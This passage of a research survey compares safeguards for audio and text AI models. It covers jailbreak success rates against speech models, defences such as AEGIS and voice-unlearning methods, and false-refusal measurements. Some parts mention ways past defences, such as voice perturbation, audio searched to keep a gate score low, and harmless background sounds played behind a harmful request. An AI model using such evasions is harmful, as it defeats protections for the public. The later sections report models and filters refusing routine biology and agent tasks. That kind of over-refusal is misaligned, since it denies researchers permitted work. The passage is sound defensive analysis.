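|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Jailbreak text read aloud | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Request framed as a story or role-play | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Request hidden in harmless material | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Best of 20 changes to the voice | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Best of 20 changes to the recording | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
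| Average success rate | 24.5% | 16.5% | 6.4% |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

The input classifier stopped almost every jailbreak that someone simply read aloud, but it did very little against an attacker who kept changing the language, accent, emotion or speed of the voice. Those attacks had 20 tries and the others had one, so some of their success comes from the extra tries. Feng and colleagues also found that changing the voice took about 75 seconds per request, mostly to generate speech, compared with 11 to 12 seconds for the three jailbreaks that reword the request.

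The defensive prompt protected much better but made the models refuse nearly half of the harmless requests, which would make most voice assistants useless. The input classifier was also a poor trade-off, since it lowered the average attack success rate by 8 percentage points but raised false refusals by almost 14. It needed little computing time, at 0.14 seconds per request.

The study didn't test output classifiers. Peng and colleagues tested them, along with several system prompts, but not an input classifier. The averages below cover plain spoken requests and eight kinds of jailbreak.

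| Defence | Place | Plain requests | Persuasive rewording | AdvWave | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21.5% | 90.4% | 96.2% | 53.7% |
| Llama Guard | Output | 0.4% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 35.7% |
| Azure content filter | Output | 12.6% | 84.2% | 80.6% | 43.1% |
| AdaShield | System prompt | 9.4% | 57.2% | 75.9% | 34.1% |

Llama Guard stopped nearly all the harmful answers to plain requests, but more than 80% of the strongest attacks still succeeded. These attack figures make the filter look weaker than it is, because each attack gets many tries. The persuasion attack counts as a success if any of 40 rewordings works. If the tries were independent, a 4.2% chance per try would be enough for an 82% success rate. AdvWave repeatedly rewrites a request in response to the answers it receives.

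AdaShield did slightly better on average but reduced accuracy on spoken general-knowledge questions by up to 6.3%. The output filters had little effect on accuracy, so an output filter is the better choice for most services. However, general-knowledge questions are a weak test of false refusals because few of them sound dangerous.

The two studies used different models, attacks and graders, so their averages can't show whether checking spoken requests works better than checking the answers. To settle that, a study would need to run the same classifier on both requests and answers, as in Microsoft's text experiment. Neither study tested concept removal.

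### A gate inside the model

A jailbroken audio model's activations may still contain information about the harm in a request it answers. Liao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations at each layer of six audio models to distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones that the models had answered unsafely. The two kinds of request became easier to tell apart in the middle and later layers, but the probability that the model would start a refusal stayed near zero.

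Their defence uses this information in two steps. A small network, the gate, reads the activations at one middle layer and gives the request a risk score g between 0 and 1. If g is above a threshold, the system switches on small trained additions, called adapters, in the later layers:

h ← h + α × g × B(A(h))

Here h is the activation at a layer, A and B are small trained matrices, and α sets the strength of the correction. The system raises α until the model meets a preset criterion for refusing. The defence is an activation probe that turns on extra refusal training when a request looks risky.

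Across the six models and three sets of jailbreaks, *AEGIS* cut the average share of unsafe answers from 17.9% to 0.4%. The gate and adapters had been trained on other examples from the same sets. When the researchers left a whole set out of training and tested on it, the average was 2.6%. That is still low, but Voxtral Small gave unsafe answers to 10.3% of the attacks in one left-out set and 13.2% in another.

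False refusals on harmless prompts that sound dangerous rose by 6.3 percentage points on average, from about 17% to 23%. Liao and colleagues call this increase marginal, but the rate nearly doubled for Gemma 4 E4B, from 10.8% to 21.2%, and more than tripled for Voxtral Small, from 3.2% to 10.9%. The gate does limit the increase, which for Qwen2-Audio was 5.3 points with the gate and 21.9 points with the adapters always on.

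The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test attacks designed to beat the gate. Someone with the model's weights could search for a recording that keeps g low, or remove the gate and adapters. Until someone tries such a search, the 0.4% result applies only to a fixed set of attacks.

Whether the models "recognise" harm is also less certain. Many of the harmful recordings contained overlapping speakers or altered audio, so a classifier could partly be detecting what a jailbreak sounds like. At layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni, Foo and Lee could separate harmful prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly, but erasing the direction that separated them barely changed the model's tendency to refuse. A layer can therefore contain information that has little effect on the answer. For a defence, working on unfamiliar jailbreaks matters more than what the model recognises.

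### What background sound adds

A question about killing an opponent can be harmless if the microphone also picks up a video game. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether audio models take such sounds into account. It combined 500 harmful-sounding spoken requests with background sounds from settings such as kitchens, farms and sports, which made the requests innocent. Human raters checked a sample and judged 92% of the requests harmful on their own and 95% harmless with the background.

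The 12 models refused between 17.8% and 66.2% of the harmless combinations. The published scores also make it possible to work out how often each model refused the same speech without any background:

| Model | Speech alone refused | Speech with innocent background refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Audio | 41.6% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.6% | 43.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 82.6% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 83.4% | 17.8% |

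The background had almost no effect on how often GPT-Audio refused. It had a large effect on Qwen2-Audio, an older and smaller model, though any added noise might have caused some of that effect.

False refusals fell for every model when the researchers also provided a written description of the background. Prompting the model to think about the whole scene first cut the rate from 43% to 18% for GPT-Audio and from 31% to 5% for Gemini 3 Flash. The models could therefore often judge the situation correctly when the input directed them to it.

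If two spoken requests have the same words but different background sounds, and only one should be answered, an input classifier that reads only the transcript can't get both right. Using the background sound is also risky, because an attacker can play kitchen noises behind a harmful question. A service should let background sound justify answering a request only where a mistaken answer would do little damage.

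Transcription can also protect people, because a text model that receives only a transcript can't identify a stranger from the sound of their voice. GPT-4o receives the audio itself, so OpenAI had to train it to refuse such requests. The rate of correct refusals rose from 83% to 98%. The deployed model correctly handled 83% of permitted requests, such as naming the source of a famous quotation.

### Checking the output voice

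OpenAI created preset voices with actors and trained GPT-4o to speak only in those voices. To guard against imitations of the user, an output classifier compares the voice with the chosen preset as GPT-4o generates the audio, and stops the audio if the two don't match.

In OpenAI's tests, the classifier's recall was 1.0 for meaningful deviations from the preset voice. Precision, the share of flagged conversations that contained a deviation, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages. The tests included other preset voices, recordings of people and cases in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt. The perfect recall is less certain because OpenAI doesn't give the number of samples or define "meaningful".

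A precision of 0.96 could also mean many false alarms in practice. If half of the test conversations contained a wrong voice, the classifier would have flagged about 4.2% of the normal ones. At that rate, if one in 10,000 real conversations contained a wrong voice, the classifier would interrupt more than 400 normal conversations for each real problem. OpenAI doesn't report what share of its test conversations contained a wrong voice or how often one occurs in real use, so there could be far fewer false alarms.

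This check is unusually easy because it compares the output with a known voice and doesn't have to identify whose voice the model is imitating. Its definition of a disallowed output is almost as clear as the one in the Purple Problem. A service that clones voices from customers' recordings can't use the same rule, because its purpose is to produce new voices. It would have to check who is speaking in the recording and whether that person agreed.

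GPT-Live may depend less on such a classifier. OpenAI says testers who tried the model without its external checks found its behaviour on voice cloning and impersonation "policy-compliant by default". OpenAI gives no figures for this, or for the accuracy of any voice-matching check on the newer model.

### Removing a speaker's voice

Concept removal is a particular problem with voices because some speech generators can imitate a person from three seconds of audio, even if they weren't trained on that person's voice. Deleting the person's recordings from the training data therefore doesn't protect them. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered language models had a similar weakness when a prompt supplied the missing facts, and users of voice-cloning products normally supply the missing voice.

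Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, therefore train a generator to respond differently to protected speakers. Their main method, teacher-guided unlearning, works in three steps:

1. A frozen copy of the original model receives only a text and reads it in a random voice.
2. The model in training receives the same text and a recording of a protected speaker, and training pushes it to reproduce the random-voice reading.
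3. On other speakers, the model continues its ordinary training in voice cloning.

The loss is 0.2 × L(keep) + 0.8 × L(forget), where L(forget) covers the protected speakers and L(keep) covers the others. The random voice matters because a user could reverse a fixed disguise, for example by raising the pitch again if the model had only lowered it.

The researchers call this unlearning, but it is closer to refusal training. The model can still copy voices in general, but it learns not to when given a recording of particular people. An attacker might therefore bypass the refusal by altering the recording or fine-tuning the model.

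*Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) compared this method with a simpler version and with the paper's own method, TruS, which changes activations during generation without changing the weights. A higher score means the generated voice matched the recording more closely. The training times are for two graphics processors.

| Method | Training time | Match to protected speakers | Match to other speakers |
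|---|---|---|---|
| Original model (F5-TTS) | – | 0.657 | 0.678 |
| Sample-guided unlearning | 48 hours | 0.106 | 0.290 |
| Teacher-guided unlearning | 430 hours | 0.510 | 0.549 |
| TruS | None | 0.477 | 0.678 |

Sample-guided unlearning hid the protected voices well but ruined the model's ability to clone anyone else. Teacher-guided unlearning was barely selective, lowering the match by 0.15 for protected speakers and 0.13 for the others. Lee and colleagues had to rebuild it for F5-TTS, so it might do better on the model Kim and colleagues designed it for.

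TruS first averages the activations X for 30 other speakers. The difference between a protected speaker's activations and that average, scaled to length 1, gives a direction S. At selected layers and steps, TruS then makes this change:

X ← X − 1.2 × (X · S) × S

If the average is (0, 2) and the protected speaker's activations are (5, 2), then S is (1, 0). TruS subtracts 6 from the first number and leaves the second unchanged, which gives (−1, 2). This is meant to remove the part that identifies the speaker and keep the words and emotion.

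TruS also worked on speakers outside the training data, lowering the match from 0.668 to 0.488, though the word error rate rose from 2.0% to 3.3%. It needs only one recording of a person, so a company could add them to the protected list without retraining the model.

Lee and colleagues assumed the perfect preservation of other voices shown in the table. TruS switches on only for protected speakers, so they reused the original model's scores for everyone else. A real service would first have to recognise whose voice the user has uploaded, and they report no error rate for that step. A service that can recognise a protected voice could also refuse the upload, which would prevent the imitation completely.

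It is also unclear whether a match of 0.48 is low enough to stop a scam, because the study doesn't report whether relatives or a bank's voice check would still accept the generated voice. The score has no fixed meaning either, since the unprotected original model scored only 0.217 on a set of emotional recordings. A user could turn TruS off if the model's weights were open, so it is only useful on a hosted service.

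### Copied music

OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests for copyrighted material, adapted text filters to audio conversations and added filters that block any output containing music. In the early version of the voice mode, it also told the model not to sing at all. OpenAI gives no success or false-positive rates for these measures.

Blocking all music is reasonable for a voice assistant, but a music generator has to distinguish copied songs from new ones. A prompt check could catch a request that names a song or an artist, though not a vague description that happens to produce the same melody. If users can upload audio, the service also has to check the uploads. An output check could compare the finished audio with a catalogue of recordings, but it might miss a copied melody in a new arrangement. None of the studies here measured these checks at a commercial music or voice-cloning service.

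*No Encore* (2025) examines whether existing unlearning methods can erase particular pieces from a text-to-music model. It counts a method as successful if the model no longer generates those pieces from the prompts paired with them and performs as well as before on every other prompt.

These conditions are too weak for copyright protection. They don't cover reworded requests for the same song, so a model could meet them and still produce the song when a user describes it differently. Read literally, the second condition even requires the reworded request to keep working. A better test would judge the music the model produces, whatever the prompt, and would be repeated after fine-tuning the model on other songs. Harmless fine-tuning made image generators able to depict erased celebrities again, and the same could happen with music.

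## Measurements of false refusals

A service can lower its attack success rate by refusing more requests of every kind. In the speech tests, the system prompt that best stopped jailbreaks also made the models refuse nearly half of the harmless requests. Researchers measure false refusals either by writing harmless requests that look harmful or by counting refusals in real traffic. The two methods can give very different figures for the same classifier.

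### Harmless requests that look harmful

For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions by hand, 25 for each of ten types. Some contain a word with a second, dangerous meaning ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"). Others set violence in a video game or ask for the definition of a crime. The researchers also made 200 unsafe questions by slightly editing the safe ones, for example by changing killing a Python process to killing a person. People labelled every answer as compliance, partial refusal or full refusal.

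| Model (2023) | Safe questions fully refused | Partly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

Both Llama rows come from the same weights, so the system prompt accounts for the whole difference. Meta dropped that prompt after criticism. Mistral 7B's near-perfect score is misleading because the model also complied with more unsafe questions than any other. A test for false refusals therefore also needs a set of unsafe requests.

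Röttger and colleagues attribute false refusals to oversensitivity to particular words. With its original prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that had a safe context, although it mostly recognised the context.

A later benchmark, OR-Bench, has 80,000 prompts. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) note that, of the 32 models tested on OR-Bench, those with stronger safety alignment over-refused more. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes the same problem in refusal training, where teaching a model to refuse more toxic prompts may also make it refuse more of the harmless prompts that resemble them.

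These benchmarks are good at finding false refusals, but they can't measure how often ordinary users run into them, because few people ask a chatbot questions like how to blow up a fake hospital for a film.

### Refusals in real traffic

An operator can measure refusals on the requests people actually make by taking a random sample of conversations and comparing the system's refusals with and without a classifier. The operator can also run the classifier on live traffic without letting it block anything, and count what it flags.

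A classifier can do badly on a benchmark and well on traffic because borderline requests are rare. Suppose 0.5% of traffic is borderline but harmless, and a classifier wrongly blocks 20% of that and 0.01% of everything else. Its overall false-positive rate is

0.005 × 20% + 0.995 × 0.01% ≈ 0.11%

The false refusal rate on a benchmark of borderline requests could be 20% even if the rate across all requests is much lower, and both figures would be correct. A biologist may experience a rate close to 20%, while most users rarely meet a false refusal.

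Sharma and colleagues allowed for this difference when they set their thresholds. They accepted an increase in false positives of up to 5% on OR-Bench, but only up to 0.5% on multi-turn WildChat conversations.

The block rate in user traffic counts correct blocks as well as mistakes unless someone reviews the flagged conversations. It also depends on who still uses the service. If chemists leave because the system keeps blocking them, the rate falls even though the classifier hasn't improved.

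### Anthropic's figures, from 44% to 0.05%

Anthropic has published several refusal rates for its weapons classifiers. They look like a single downward trend, but they measure different things.

| System | Rules cover | Rate | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty prototype, published 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | about 44% | All traffic refused |
| Improved classifiers | The same four areas | about 1.74% | False positives on traffic, apparently a total |
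| Improved classifiers | Chemical weapons only | 0.38 points | Increase over the unguarded model |
| Production system, December 2025 | The same four areas | 0.05% | All queries that the classifiers flagged |

The fall from 44% to 1.74% is a large improvement. Sharma and colleagues expanded the list of permitted topics, reset the thresholds and trained on more varied data. In early experiments, they also reduced false positives by adding topics that a classifier tended to over-refuse to the permitted list and retraining it. The change from 1.74% to 0.38 points is harder to interpret because the rules became narrower and the second figure is an increase rather than a rate.

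When Anthropic announced the work, it said the 0.38-point increase was not statistically significant. The increase amounts to 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. But if the company ran both systems on the same conversations and answers, adding classifiers could only have added refusals. The increase would then be real, though its size would be uncertain, very roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points.

The newer design explains little of the fall from 0.38% to 0.05%, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as substantial. In their own comparison, the older design, with separate input and output classifiers, had a rate of only 0.073%. The single exchange classifier had a rate of 0.038% and the first cascade 0.036%, both lower than the production system's 0.05%. Part of the fall may come from the units, since the 0.38% comes from a sample of conversations and the 0.05% counts queries. A conversation can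 contain several queries, each with its own chance of a false alarm.

The chemical-weapons classifiers blocked chemistry questions much more often than general traffic. Sharma and colleagues tested them on 1,000 chemistry-related queries from WildChat. The model itself refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase on general traffic. On chemistry questions from two standard tests, the classifiers' false-positive rate was 1.5% for MMLU and 26% for the much harder GPQA.

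A person who had 20 ordinary conversations a day would therefore get an extra refusal about once every two weeks. Someone who asked 20 chemistry questions a day would get about two every three days. Larger classifiers generally made fewer false refusals at the same level of robustness, so the problem may shrink as classifiers improve.

### Why most blocks can be wrong

Even a very low false-positive rate produces mostly wrong blocks if harmful requests are rare enough. If p is the share of exchanges that are harmful, R is recall and F is the false-positive rate, the share of blocks that are correct is

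R × p / [R × p + F × (1 − p)]

A hypothetical service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100, or 1 in 100,000, are harmful. A classifier with 96% recall would block 96 of them. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, it would also block about 5,000 harmless exchanges, so fewer than one in 50 blocks would be correct.

Suppose a second check then examines everything the first one flagged. It confirms 98% of the harmful exchanges and clears 95% of the harmless ones.

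| False-positive rate of first check | Second check | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | No | 96 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.38% | No | 96 | 38,000 | 0.25% |
| 0.05% | Yes | 94 | 250 | 27% |
| 0.38% | Yes | 94 | 1,900 | 4.7% |

The second check removes thousands of wrong blocks but also two correct ones. It would help much less if it made the same mistakes as the first. In the tests with Jev, reviewing only the doubtful cases helped little.

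Anthropic's 0.05% is the rate after a second check. Cunningham and colleagues' probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, which would be 550,000 exchanges a day at this hypothetical service. The combined score would clear about 99% of them. Blocking them all would make the service unusable.

An operator could also run the classifier on fewer subjects. Suppose chemistry makes up 2% of the traffic, or 200,000 exchanges, and includes all 100 harmful ones. If the classifier ran only on chemistry and its false-positive rate stayed at 0.05%, it would wrongly block about 100 exchanges, and about half of its blocks would be correct.

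That estimate is too optimistic, because false alarms are more common on chemistry questions. If the rate there were nine times as high, the classifier would wrongly block 900 exchanges, and about a tenth of its blocks would be correct. If nearly all of the original 5,000 wrong blocks were on chemistry questions, ignoring other subjects would prevent almost none of them. The operator would then need narrower rules within chemistry.

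Nobody outside the companies knows the real share of harmful requests, so these percentages are only illustrations. A service might also reasonably accept 50 wrong blocks for each correct one if the correct blocks prevent something terrible and the wrong ones only slightly inconvenience users.

### What a false refusal costs the user

When an input classifier wrongly blocks a prompt, the user gets no output and often no useful explanation, so they may not know what to change. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* points out that services present refusals from different layers as a single block, with little indication of the cause.

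A model that refuses can at least explain itself, and the user can reply, but the model may also lecture. Llama 2 answered the question about a can of coke by calling the request harmful and illegal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) grades refusals from 1, a direct answer, to 5, which covers scolding the user, refusing safe related requests or ending the conversation. In a plain refusal rate, a brief "I can't help with that" and a grade-5 refusal count the same.

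An output check can cut off an answer after the user has started reading it. That is irritating in a chat and can be much worse when an AI agent is partway through a long job. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a researcher describes relying on Codex, the company's coding agent, to work overnight before a deadline. Codex stopped and displayed a notice about biological research. When the researcher asked for whatever part of the response was allowed, the same notice appeared. This is one person's account, and it is unclear from the notice which check stopped Codex.

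Concept removal produces no refusal, so a user may not notice when the model gives a wrong answer to a harmless question on a related subject. The unlearned language models made such errors on virology and computer security.

False-refusal benchmarks barely measure how much related knowledge a model loses when a concept is removed. Röttger and colleagues count any direct attempt to answer as full compliance, however inaccurate it is, so a model that had lost half its knowledge of biology could still get a perfect score on the safe questions. A fair comparison of concept removal with input checks, trained refusals and output checks would also have to test accuracy on subjects close to the removed one.

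Switching to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable, is usually the mildest of these failures. It matters most to specialists who need the stronger model for their work.

### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI changed its refusal training when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. It had trained earlier models to either comply or refuse based on the request, which works badly when the same question could come from an engineer or an attacker. The new method, which OpenAI calls safe completions, is based on the answer instead and rewards the model for being as helpful as it can within the safety policy. The model can therefore explain a subject in general terms, leave out the dangerous details and tell the user that it has done so.

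This is a sensible change for dual-use questions, where a flat refusal doesn't help the engineer and full compliance may help the attacker. But it makes false refusals harder to count. If a model offers only a safe alternative, *XSTest* counts the response as a full refusal, while the five-grade scale scores it 2 if the alternative is useful. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 leading models tended to give hedged or partial help with dual-use biology, which a simple count of refusals doesn't capture.

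Safe completions also can't help when a separate filter blocks the request first. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 61 routine biology tasks adapted from published research. OpenAI's filter blocked GPT-5.5 on 40% of them, and the model itself refused another 4%. GPT-5.5 presumably had safe-completion training, though the study doesn't test its effect. On these tasks, better refusal training would have made little difference unless OpenAI also changed the filter.

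### Refusals of ordinary biology

Weidener and colleagues designed *RefusalBench* to separate the subject of a request from its form. Each of 47 protein-design tasks comes in three versions that differ mainly in the protein. The benign version uses a human protein with no biosecurity flags, such as a common cancer-drug target. The borderline version uses a protein from a more dangerous organism, and the dual-use version uses a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. In May 2026, the researchers ran every prompt five times on each of 19 models.

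| Model | Benign version refused | Dual-use version refused | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 66.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 13.2 |

Kimi refused almost everything, so ranking the models by overall refusal rate would make it look the most cautious. Grok was best at telling the benign versions of tasks from the dual-use ones. Refusals of benign tasks more than doubled from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, while refusals of dual-use tasks were already at 100%.

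Refusal rates also varied by type of task. Four Claude models together refused 10% of benign requests to predict a protein's structure and 84% of benign requests to design an enzyme. Nearly all refusals from Anthropic's models gave the same policy reason, which suggests a filter with standard messages more than case-by-case judgement by the model.

A large difference between the columns isn't always good, because some refusals of dual-use prompts may also be mistakes. One dual-use prompt asks for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which is how many antitoxins work. Newer models have also been released since these measurements, and their refusal rates may differ.

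*BioSecBench-Refusal* found a similar problem in longer tasks that require working with data files. Wintermute and colleagues added 46 fictional tasks with a concealed hazard, such as a request to produce a protein that the agent can recognize as a toxin by inspecting the attached sequence. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, the systems refused 7–74% of the routine tasks and 1–62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every system refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

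That result is less damning than it sounds. The researchers hid the hazards from anything that reads only the request, so an input classifier that never opens the attached file can't detect that the protein is a toxin. Many of the routine tasks contained alarming words, and the researchers don't claim that those tasks are perfectly safe. But systems that refused more of one set also tended to refuse more of the other (a correlation of 0.91), which supports the researchers' view that the filters mostly react to wording.

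### Blocked researchers and trusted access

Scientists' accounts fit these results, though they come from people who chose to complain. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle, a bioengineer and co-author of the benchmark, as saying "my daily experience is one of frustration." In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a researcher responding to the Nigerian government's call for Lassa fever vaccines describes safeguards interfering with the work.

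Anthropic acknowledged in August that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, even after the update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. It cited the blood-pressure drug captopril to show why legitimate biology questions are hard to separate from dangerous ones, because scientists developed the drug by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. The 85% is a relative reduction, so readers can't tell from it how many legitimate questions the classifier still blocks.

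The evidence from security work is thinner. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions. If many of them left, Anthropic's traffic figures would no longer include their blocked work.

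Trusted access checks the user as well as the request. BioTIER, a benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, accounts for this in its scoring. According to *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, models should refuse the most dangerous prompts for everyone. They should refuse another 149 dual-use prompts for the public but answer them for verified researchers, and they should always answer 144 harmless prompts on related biology. Whether a refusal is correct can therefore depend on the user, which a single false-refusal rate doesn't capture.

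Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals more permissive biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says the company has also enrolled the first participants in a scheme, developed with the US government, for using its Mythos models in life-sciences research. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says security teams can apply for access to advanced hacking capabilities through a separate programme. None of these pages gives the number of applicants, the waiting time or the share rejected, so it isn't possible to say how much blocked work the schemes have restored.

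Checking credentials also can't establish what someone intends to do. The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic cut off several users this year after their activity looked close to weapons work. The company doesn't know whether they were trying to make a weapon, so it can't know whether those blocks were false refusals.
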